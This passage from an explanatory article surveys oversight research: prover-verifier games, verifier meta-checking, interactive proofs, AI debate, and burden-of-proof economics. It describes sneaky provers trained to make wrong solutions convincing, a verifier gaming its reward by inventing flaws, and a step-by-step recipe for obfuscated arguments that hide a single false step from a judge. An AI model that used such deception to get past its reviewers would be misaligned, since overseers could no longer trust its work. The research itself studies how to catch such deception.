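3. The prover also starts from its original weights. For each problem it gets a part at random and writes a batch of solutions, the verifier scores them, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a high reward.
4. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. Those wrong solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

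Only the data carries over between rounds. A trick that worked in one round should fail in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

The reward that worked best depends on how a solution's score compares with the batch average. If the score is above average, the reward is the difference between the two when the solution's correctness matches the prover's assigned role, and minus that difference when it doesn't. If the score is below average, the reward is −1 either way. For example, if four solutions score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.5. The first two get rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 if their correctness matches the role, or −1.5 and −0.5 if it doesn't, and the last two each get −1.

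| Solution | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The third row builds a default-reject rule into the reward. A helpful prover that is right but unconvincing gets −1, the same as for an unconvincing mistake and less than for a mildly convincing mistake. Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting correctness first, with the verifier's score as the reward if the solution matched the prover's role and −2 otherwise, but training went worse. They suspect that the two provers quickly settled into different styles, which let the verifier sort solutions by style instead of looking for errors.

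Training requires the answer key at every stage, to label the verifier's data and to decide whether each prover has done its job. The bank would have to collect thousands of software changes that someone already knows to be safe or faulty. The key also covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky prover's mistakes on one problem became harder to find. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By round 3, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is now correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

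### What the training achieved in 2024

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to fool them, using three different rewards. The attacks took longer to succeed in later rounds. After the first round, none succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

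The verifier could also be too small or too large. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions turned into gibberish. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself, though they don't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. Using the largest available verifier may therefore not make verification safer.

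To test whether people could check the solutions too, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each one and collected 15,983 judgements. Some solutions came from a comparison model trained only to get the right answer. That model learned to solve each problem in several ways at once, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate over successive rounds, and eventually did about as well as they had with the original model, whose style came from human-written maths.

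People found sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but this evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or tiredness may have affected the results. The study also provides little evidence about how well a reviewer would do with a whole afternoon and 4,000 lines to read.

### From final answers to proofs

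Language models have since mastered much harder contests with numerical answers, and some developers have moved on to proofs, which have no final number to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) alternately trained a verifier and a prover on contest mathematics. They gathered 17,503 problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of the proofs at 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier learned to list a proof's flaws and predict its grade.

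The verifier could still earn the full reward on a faulty proof by giving it a 0 and inventing a flaw. Counting wrong grades would not reveal the problem, because the grade was right. But a prover can't use an invented flaw to repair its proof, and a verifier that invents flaws may well do so in correct proofs too. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed flaws existed and justified the grade, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as judged by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its grades stayed the same.

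The prover earns 0.76 times the verifier's grade for its proof, plus up to 0.24 for an honest assessment of its own work. A correct proof that the prover also assesses as correct therefore earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the prover explains accurately why it fails, and nothing if the prover rates it perfect. Kirchner's helpful prover received no such reward for admitting failure. Under a default-reject rule, admitting failure forfeits only reward that the prover would have lost anyway, and it saves the verifier work.

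Shao and colleagues used no sneaky prover. Their verifier saw harder cases as the prover improved and its remaining mistakes became subtler. In the last two rounds, they replaced human grades with automatic labels. They had the verifier read each new proof many times and labelled the proof correct if the meta-verifier upheld none of the flaws it reported. This is a default-accept rule for making training data, so if the verifier always misses a flaw, it is trained to accept proofs with that flaw. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts in spot checks.

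For the hardest problems, the system kept revising a pool of proofs until one passed all 64 readings or it had gone through 16 rounds. Expert graders found that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest on which the best human scored 90. The fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 readings. A trained verifier can therefore apply a very strict rule without rejecting good proofs, at least at this level. But the prover was trying to write correct proofs, so these results are much weaker evidence about a prover that is trying to deceive.

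### The legibility tax

Training for checkability made Kirchner's prover less accurate. The model trained only for correctness got about 80 percent of the problems right, and the helpful prover got about 60 percent. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover kept half of the correctness-only model's improvement over their shared starting point. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. It consists of questions the model could have answered correctly, which don't appear among the verifier's false rejections because the prover never gives the right answer.

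Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trace the tax to an awkward definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues require that on every problem the helpful prover is correct and the verifier accepts its solution. Kim and Lee object that this combines two requirements, solving the problem and convincing the verifier. A model that solves 70 problems out of 100 and convinces the verifier of all 70 solutions would fail this definition because of the other 30, even though nothing is wrong with its 70 proofs. Kim and Lee's definition requires only that the verifier accepts the solution if it is correct.

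Their definition is closer to the usual one, but a prover that is always wrong satisfies it automatically. Something else therefore has to ensure that the answers are correct.

Kim and Lee train a separate model, the solver, only for correctness and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's working so that the verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, the translator is given the true answer and argues for a different one. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar division of labour. Kim and Lee tried it on 16,000 grade-school problems with small, old models. They based the solver and translator on Llama-2-7B and the verifier on Qwen2-1.5B.

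| System | Correct answers on the test |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so the tax nearly disappeared. It is harder to say how much of the single prover's deficit came from the mixed definition. That prover had to write its proof without first working through the problem privately, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause. They also stopped its training at round 4. The figures cover answers before the verifier has ruled on them. Under a default-reject rule, a designer also needs to know how many correct answers the verifier accepts.

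A faithful translator has to write up the solver's wrong answers too, and here 43 percent of the solver's answers were wrong. Kim and Lee tried to discourage the translator from making wrong answers convincing. When the solver is wrong, a translation that scores above its group's average loses points in proportion to how far above it is. But a translation that scores below the average loses 2 points, and in a group of four, one that scores above it can lose at most about 1.7, so the translator is still better off making a wrong answer moderately convincing.

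Kim and Lee ran no human study, and one of their examples suggests why it would be useful. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before training, the translator worked out 3 × 42 = 126 and then added 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it gave only the first calculation, followed by "Answer: 168". Kim and Lee describe this as a shorter proof that gets to the point, but it leaves out the addition. The sneaky translator's solution from the same round has the same steps but ends with 126, so the reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right.

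### Letting the verifier ask questions

In all these games, the verifier can't reply to the prover. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) lets the verifier ask questions over several rounds. In theory this is a large gain, because many claims have an interactive proof but no known short written one.

Hammond and Adam-Day also found that the guarantee Anil and colleagues had proved depends on restricting which strategies the players may use. Without those restrictions, an equilibrium no longer ensures a valid protocol, partly because the original game averages the verifier's losses over all questions. A verifier that a prover can fool on one question in a thousand has a very low average loss, but it is not sound. Hammond and Adam-Day instead score both players on the worst case, and they show that valid proof systems then correspond to approximate Stackelberg equilibria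 with the verifier leading. Nobody can compute the worst case over every possible program, though, and their experiments trained on ordinary samples.

In one experiment, a verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points each were the same apart from their labels, a task it was too weak to do alone. When it could ask the prover questions, it learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. One simple strategy available to it was to pick a random point in one graph and ask for the matching point in the other. A verifier that only receives a message can't do this, and the one-message game brought no improvement.

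The other experiment is close to the bank's problem. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Hammond and Adam-Day had planted a bug in half of the programs, typically by changing about seven characters. Letting the verifier question the prover improved accuracy by around 11 percent over a verifier trained to work alone. A version with two provers that could not communicate with each other did about as well, and it had the fewest programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts.

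When both sides make mistakes, requiring more checks makes the reviewer more likely to reject a good claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses a review in which a person accepts a claim after enough successful checks, rejects it at the first failed check, and rejects it by default when time runs out. Suppose each question at the bank exposes a faulty change with probability 0.2. A good change also fails each question with probability 0.02, because the prover sometimes answers badly or the reviewer misreads a good answer. To bring false acceptances below 1 percent, the reviewer needs 21 successful checks, since 0.8²¹ ≈ 0.009. A good change passes all 21 with probability 0.98²¹, or about 65 percent. If the reviewer has time for only 15 questions that afternoon, no change can meet the standard and the rule rejects everything.

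The calculation requires the probability that each check will expose a false claim, however cleverly the prover answers. That probability can be worked out if each check is picked at random from a fixed set of requirements, but it is usually a guess if the check is a question about ordinary prose.

The simplest way to make a verifier question the prover is to write its instructions by hand. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which calls its method prover-verifier deliberation, uses a prompt that tells the verifier to challenge by default, aim at the weakest part of the argument, and accept only if every part is specific and checkable. When *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* tested this method on two sets of expert-level questions, the verifier rejected most of the deliberately wrong arguments in two stress tests. But the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the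 rest for only some pairs of models.

### Failures to look for

A verifier can drift towards rejecting everything. Hammond and Adam-Day saw this in their debate protocol and in the verifier that worked alone. They used expert iteration, which trains a model on its own successful attempts. Suppose a verifier sees 50 correct programs and 50 faulty ones, and accepts 15 of the correct and 5 of the faulty. It is right 60 times, and 45 of those are rejections. The next round's training data therefore contains three rejections for every acceptance, even though half of the programs were correct. Overall accuracy can hide the problem, so a developer should track the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts.

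To fix this, Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the verifier's verdict with the true one in some of the training examples, and varied that share during training. Acceptance rates recovered, and every protocol did better on its worst cases. The verifier working alone also became much more accurate, so part of the earlier advantage of questioning may have come from a fault in how the lone verifier was trained.

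The sneaky prover can also stop finding new tricks. OpenAI ends training when the sneaky prover can no longer fool the verifier, but that can also happen because the prover has stopped exploring. In Kim and Lee's run of the older method, the sneaky prover failed to catch up with the helpful one in round 4 after eight passes through the data, and they stopped there. To tell whether the verifier has become hard to fool or the prover has stalled, a developer can freeze the verifier and train a new attacker against it, preferably with a different reward and more computing power. If the new attacker soon succeeds, the old one had stalled.

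It also helps to check whether the two provers have developed different styles. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to guess which prover had written a solution. By the end of the first round it was almost always right, so the verifier could also have learned to recognize the prover instead of checking the solution. By the last round the small model's accuracy was close to chance. With the reward that put correctness first, the model could tell the provers apart throughout training.

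Finally, solutions that a small model can check may not be any easier for people to check, and researchers don't agree on how to measure legibility. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the opening parts of 84,396 reasoning traces and recorded how often they then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models that wrote the traces, came second to last on this measure, although its traces were among the shortest and least repetitive. A developer who rewards brevity could therefore get text that omits what a weaker reader needs. Scores on the measure helped predict whether weak models could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but were less predictive when the reasoning depended on facts.

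Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students and three language models to judge answers to competition maths problems, with and without the written justification. When the language models had to answer immediately, the justification raised their accuracy from 55 to 85 percent. The students' accuracy was 84 percent without it and 81 percent with it. That drop is only four judgements out of 152, so it may be chance, but the students showed no sign of the models' large gain. The students could already work out much of the answer for themselves, so a stronger test would use problems they couldn't solve.

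Common training methods can make this worse. Zhu and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3.1, at different stages of its training. They looked at wrong answers that AI raters had accepted before seeing any justification. After the model had been trained on example responses, reading its justifications led the raters to reject 72 percent of these answers. After further training on which responses people prefer, the rate fell to 60 percent.

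## Adding an opponent: who should win when neither side can find the flaw

A judge who can't find the mistake in an answer may still recognise it when somebody else points it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) therefore proposes giving the AI an opponent of equal strength, which looks for mistakes. The judge only has to decide whether the opponent has found one.

### The debate game

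Two AIs see the same question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A human judge decides which AI said the most useful true things, and that AI wins while the other loses. To train them, a developer has one model play both sides, much as Go systems learn by playing against themselves.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and prefers it again when Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty is not enough to end it, because the judge may well have felt certain about Bali before anyone mentioned passports.

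A debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points. This rule keeps debates short, because the two sides follow a single line of argument instead of covering everything relevant. It also means that a debater who changes position during the debate should lose.

The proposal works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as a question for experiment. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two AIs debated by choosing which pixels to reveal. But neither AI could lie about a pixel, which made the judge's job much easier than it would be in a debate in sentences.

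### How a short debate can settle a huge question

Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16. There are six, and Bob can expose the error without listing the primes.

1. Alice must divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the three.
2. She says one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the two.
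3. She says one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob challenges the latter.
4. She says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob challenges 15, and the judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5.

This is a recursive debate, which splits a claim into subclaims, then does the same to one of those, until it reaches a subclaim the judge can decide directly. The judge did a few additions and checked one number. Bob made four choices for 16 numbers, and he would need 300 choices for all the numbers up to 2³⁰⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If Alice tells the truth, Bob has no winning challenge.

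Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. They replaced the human judge with a fast program H, which reads the question q and the debate and outputs 1 if Alice wins. If each side makes one statement, Alice can win when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1,

where x is her statement and y is Bob's reply. Longer debates add more layers of "there is" and "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE, the same class of polynomial-memory questions that interactive proofs can settle.

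The proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power, and Bob needs that power to work out which half of the range contains the false count. Without it he has to guess, and one wrong guess can take the debate into a part of the range where all of Alice's numbers are true, in which case she wins.

Irving and colleagues also considered questions that the debaters can't settle. Somebody always wins the basic game, so they suggested that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. For example, Alice might claim that a board game is too long to resolve in a debate of 100 moves. The two then play, and if Bob can't win within 100 moves, Alice has justified her claim. If the judge rewards such arguments too readily, the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything. A developer would notice if an AI pleaded ignorance all the time, but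 might miss cases where it should have done so and didn't.

### People debating physics

*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, with people as the two debaters and the judge. They used puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the cube melts. (It stays the same, because the floating cube already pushes aside its own weight of water.) One expert honestly defended the right answer, and another defended a wrong one by any means available. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

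Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject by asking new ones. So the researchers made the debates recursive. Each side made a few short claims and objected to the other's. The next round dealt with a single objection, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

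Dishonest debaters then turned to ambiguity. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does displace more water, but that need not make the tub overflow. It could also mean the ice and the air together, which would make the tub overflow if they displaced more water, but they don't. The debater used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack, and the honest debater didn't have enough words to explain the trick.

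The remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know which claim later came under attack, so it can't tailor its answer. If the copies always give the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the claim that this meaning makes false. If they give different meanings, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers proposed either replaying the debate from the earlier point or having a teammate who had seen only the earlier part answer instead. They found the rule promising in several debates. Cross-examination also extends the theoretical result beyond PSPACE, again for debaters with unlimited computing power.

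*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes further repairs, including one for overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true. The honest debater gives that figure, and the dishonest one says 99.99 percent. If the judge simply prefers whoever gave the true outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 percent of the time. The repair is to score each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. The exaggeration then scores about 0.02 higher than the honest figure when the claim is true and about 5.3 lower when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

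Even after all these changes, the 2019 rules let an argument stand if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater can exploit this default-accept rule by making an argument too large or too confusing for anyone to find the flaw.

The problem came up in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, in which Barnes argued both sides. She believed that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle (that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) that one pipe had the higher pressure and so squirted further. In her honest role, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. The judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing overall, but the researchers didn't want to rely on that. They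 wanted debates to be decided by one small claim that a judge can check, even in a field the judge doesn't understand.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when only a few of its steps are flawed and it is too large to search for them. The honest debater, who knows that the conclusion is wrong, can therefore only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

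Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Computers can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. One test uses the fact that if n is an odd prime, then 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 3 and 5. Suppose both debaters can run such a test on RSA-2048 but neither can factor it.

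The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors. It gives the result of the test and a proof that the test is reliable, which consists of a lemma and a step from the lemma to the conclusion. The dishonest debater says that the number has no smaller prime factors. It picks a number X below the square root of RSA-2048 and makes two claims:

- no prime up to X divides it;
- no prime between X and the square root divides it.

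Together these would show that RSA-2048 is prime, since any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. In fact exactly one of them is false. The dishonest debater chooses X so that the factor seems equally likely to be on either side, which leaves the honest debater unable to say which claim is wrong. If it could always tell, about a thousand correct choices in a row would find the factor. (Barnes and Christiano leave out the square root. Without it, the honest debater always has a safe target, because RSA-2048 has one prime factor on each side of its square root.)

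The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, insisting that either the lemma or the step from it must be wrong but not saying which. The judge then hears two arguments, each met with an unspecific objection. If the judge checks individual steps, every step in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, since the two arguments look so different. They were more worried by the physics questions. They could construct hard-to-distinguish obfuscated arguments for all the questions they had been studying, using roughly this recipe:

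1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would support your answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Repeat.

Each repetition either leaves the debater defending something true or gives it another false claim to use as a premise. With enough such premises, the debater can derive almost any conclusion.

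Such arguments are hard to tell from honest ones by their form, because both are long and a single error can invalidate either. The researchers began to write out two of the honest arguments, and each had reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. To side with the honest debater on a single step, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure. If errors are independent, sixty steps that are each 99 percent certain have only about a 55 percent chance of all being correct.

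An obfuscated argument also doesn't reflect how the debater reached its view, but the same is often true of an honest expert's argument, because the expert has to replace intuition with steps a layperson can follow. The evidence here comes from a small group of people playing against each other. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, Barnes replied that the team hadn't tested this systematically.

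### One false step among 1,024

With formal logic, a debater can use the recipe to hide exactly one false statement among any number of true ones. The statement "A ⇒ F" means "if A, then F" and is false only when A is true and F is false.

Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that is 50 percent likely to be true, and argues:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

If (1) and (2) were both true, F would follow. But F is false, so (2) is false if A is true, and (1) is false if A is false. Exactly one of them is false, and finding out which one means finding out whether A is true.

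At the next level, the debater picks two more such statements, B and C, and uses them to defend (1) and (2):

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Suppose A is true. Then (1.1) and (1.2) are true, because an "if–then" statement with a true conclusion is true. But A ⇒ F is false, so (2.1) is false if C is true. If C is false, then (2.1) is true, and (2.2) is false because it has a true premise and a false conclusion.

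Now suppose A is false. Then A ⇒ F is true, and so are (2.1) and (2.2). This time (1.1) is false if B is true, and (1.2) is false if B is false.

| A | B | C | The only false statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | either | true | (2.1) |
| true | either | false | (2.2) |
| false | true | either | (1.1) |
| false | false | either | (1.2) |

If A, B and C are independent, each of the four statements has a 25 percent chance of being the false one. The debater can do the same with any statement S by picking some Q and claiming both Q ⇒ S and (Q ⇒ S) ⇒ S. If S is true, both are true, and if S is false, exactly one is false. Each level therefore doubles the number of statements and still leaves one false. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, the statements at the bottom of the tree, and any given leaf has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one.

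At the bank, a prover could defend its 4,000-line change with an argument of this size, at about four lines of code per leaf. Suppose the change has a security hole, so one leaf is false, but neither the prover nor the critic can tell which. If the reviewer checks ten leaves at random, the chance of finding the false one is 10/1,024, or about 1 percent. If the reviewer started at even odds and all ten leaves are true, the probability that the change is safe rises from 50 percent to 50.2 percent. To get above the bank's threshold of 0.9, the reviewer would need to check 911 leaves and find them all true, which is not much less work than checking all 1,024.

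After those ten checks, a default ruling has to decide the case. Suppose the reviewer sees 100 honest arguments and 100 obfuscated ones, each with 1,024 leaves. The table uses the bank's costs, 9 for a false acceptance and 1 for a false rejection.

| Default ruling | Honest arguments accepted | Obfuscated arguments accepted | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | 100 | 99 | 891 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 100 |
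| Forced choice, judge guesses | 50 | about 50 | about 496 |

The default-reject rule costs the bank least, but only because it rejects everything. If fewer than about 10 percent of the arguments were obfuscated, accepting by default would cost less.

That share will change during training, though, because accepting by default rewards obfuscated arguments. Rejecting by default lets the critic beat any complex argument by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere, so the prover has no reason to argue for a true claim that needs a complex argument. A forced choice is worse than the table suggests, because real judges don't choose at random. When the checked steps look the same on both sides, a judge will tend to pick the debater who sounds more convincing, and training will reward sounding convincing.

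Allowing a draw doesn't solve the problem either. Barnes and colleagues worried that dishonest debaters would use confusing arguments to force one. A draw lets the dishonest debater avoid a loss and gives the honest debater nothing for knowing the right answer.

### What limited debaters can support

Christiano and others had hoped that debaters wouldn't need anything like unlimited computing power. A model might have learned a shortcut that lets it answer a question quickly, even though explaining the answer in human terms would take an astronomical number of steps. In a debate, it would give only the parts of that explanation that its opponent challenged. Barnes and Christiano concluded that this hope was "overly optimistic". A shortcut that leads a model to the right answer may not help it find the flaw in an argument that takes a very different approach, as Barnes found with the water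 pipes.

In their complexity-theory analogy, limiting the debaters' computing power reduces what a judge can trust from PSPACE to MA. MA is named after Merlin, a prover who writes one proof of reasonable length, and Arthur, the verifier who checks it. The judge can then trust a conclusion only if the whole argument for it is short enough for a debater to work through. A debater with unlimited power could defend a count of the primes up to 2³⁰⁰ by explaining 300 steps of it, but one with limited power can defend only counts that it could have carried out in full.

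Debate is still useful when an argument is too long for the judge to check but short enough for the debaters to check. A model may be able to work through a million steps when the judge has time for a hundred, so the honest debater can find the flaw in such an argument and point to it. If the argument is short enough, the judge can also require the debaters to write all of it out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) turns this idea into protocols where the correct side has the advantage even when both debaters have limited time.

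Some larger arguments are also safe, because their conclusions still hold despite a few mistakes. If at least 300 of the 1,024 leaves had to be false before the conclusion failed, ten random checks would expose a false conclusion about 97 percent of the time.

Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions fit neither description. Experts are often right to be 90 percent confident in an answer even when they couldn't, in any reasonable time, write out an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence comes from having seen many similar cases. A default-reject rule therefore rejects much of what an expert knows, along with what the expert has made up.

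### Arguing about whether a flaw would have turned up

If a capable critic has searched an argument and found nothing, that ought to count for something. How much depends on the probability, d, that the critic would have found a flaw if there was one. Starting from even odds, a fruitless search raises the probability that the argument is sound to

1 / (2 − d).

The probability rises to 95 percent if d is 0.95, but only to 50.3 percent if d is 0.01, as with ten random checks of 1,024 leaves. It meets the bank's threshold of 0.9 only if d is above about 0.89. A judge who knew d would therefore know when to accept an argument by default.

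A reader of *Debate update* proposed that the honest debater start a second debate about whether the dishonest argument is the kind whose flaws are hard to find. This would work for RSA-2048. The proof behind the primality test is short enough that a competent critic could find any flaw, so failing to find one is good evidence that the proof is sound. The claim about primes up to X covers so many cases that the lack of a known counterexample is very weak evidence for it.

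Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that it would be enough, because an expert's reasons for suspicion are often hard to defend in a debate. A physicist who has solved many problems may feel that one approach gets messy while another stays clean. The feeling may be reliable, but the physicist can't break it down into steps for the judge. Barnes thinks debate is probably a poor way to supervise this kind of knowledge, which people and models get from patterns in data instead of step-by-step reasoning.

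The honest debater may also not know d, or d may actually be low. Barnes and Christiano point out that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years. A dishonest debater could also defend a false value of d with another obfuscated argument, and the judge would then have the same problem with that argument.

### Putting the burden on the better-informed party

Economists have studied a similar problem in courts, where a judge must decide how to interpret a party's silence. If the judge knows that a party has a certain document and the party withholds it, the judge can infer that the document is unhelpful to that party, who would otherwise have produced it. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, considered an arbitrator who can't verify what each side knows, so a silent party may be hiding something or may have nothing to show. Shin worked out how the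 arbitrator's decision rule should change with the quality of each side's information.

Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, build on this work and find that the burden of proof tends to belong on the better-informed party. Suppose a patient sues a doctor, the basic facts leave the odds even, and a further file would settle the matter. The doctor has the file with probability u and the patient has it with probability v. Each produces it only if it helps. A careful doctor's case ends in silence when the doctor lacks the file, and a careless doctor's case does when the patient lacks it. If nobody produces the file, the probability that the doctor was careful is therefore

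(1 − u) / ((1 − u) + (1 − v)).

If u is 0.8 and v is 0.2, this comes to 0.2, so the court should find against the doctor. If the values are swapped, it comes to 0.8, and the court should find for the doctor.

The burden also affects what the parties reveal. If the court presumes against a silent doctor, a careful doctor who has the file will produce it, so silence becomes evidence against the doctor. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares a contest between two parties with an investigation by an arbitrator alone. The contest does better even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, because a well-placed burden draws information out of "apparently inconclusive contests".

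This argument puts the burden at the bank on the AI that wrote the change, as the Maryland parents' argument did. Adding a critic of equal strength can shift that burden. No single step of a correct 1,024-step argument proves that the whole argument is free of flaws, so the prover has no decisive file to produce and u is close to 0. A critic that finds a flaw can show it, so v is the chance that the critic would find one. The formula then becomes 1/(2 − v), which is the earlier formula with v in place of d. If v is high, the critic's silence supports the prover, and the burden belongs on the critic. The same economic argument can therefore lead to a default-reject rule when the verifier is weak and a default-accept rule when the critic is strong.

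With an obfuscated argument, u and v are both close to 0, and the formula gives one half. Nobody has the file, so no burden of proof can make anyone produce it, and silence isn't evidence of anything. Demougin and Fluet find that when both parties are unlikely to have further evidence, the court's decision depends essentially on the basic facts. The bank's reviewer has few basic facts beyond how often such changes have been safe before, and most people wouldn't accept that kind of evidence against one of the prisoners in the yard.

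*Disclosure and Legal Advice* (Che and Severinov, 2017) includes cases where neither party has the evidence. In its model, parties with nothing to disclose can pay for a lawyer to avoid looking as if they are hiding something, but some parties with bad evidence do the same. An honest debater that says it can't find the flaw has a similar problem, because a dishonest one can say the same about a sound argument.

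A different economic argument still applies when both sides are equally ignorant. Hay and Spier's *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* treats the burden of proof as a way to get information to the court cheaply. The prover chose how to split its claim into steps, and it can probably choose a clearer split with less effort than the critic would need to search 1,024 leaves. That is a reason to make the prover do more of the work, as prover-estimator debate does by requiring the prover to show where a doubter's probabilities are wrong.

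## Requiring the whole argument in writing

A protocol can make the prover do more of the work by requiring the whole argument in writing, in steps small enough for a person to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, ICML 2024) presents such a protocol. The prover writes out every step, the critic names a faulty one, and the judge checks only that step.

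"Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge work quickly. The honest debater should need little more computing than it takes to answer the question, and the judge should need far less. The dishonest debater should lose even with unlimited computing power.

### Naming one faulty step

This protocol also allows steps that only a person can judge, whereas the interactive proofs of complexity theory need a mathematically exact claim. It starts from a set of instructions, which can be in ordinary language. For example, the instructions for reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn might be to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest statistically. A person has to judge whether a flaw is "clear".

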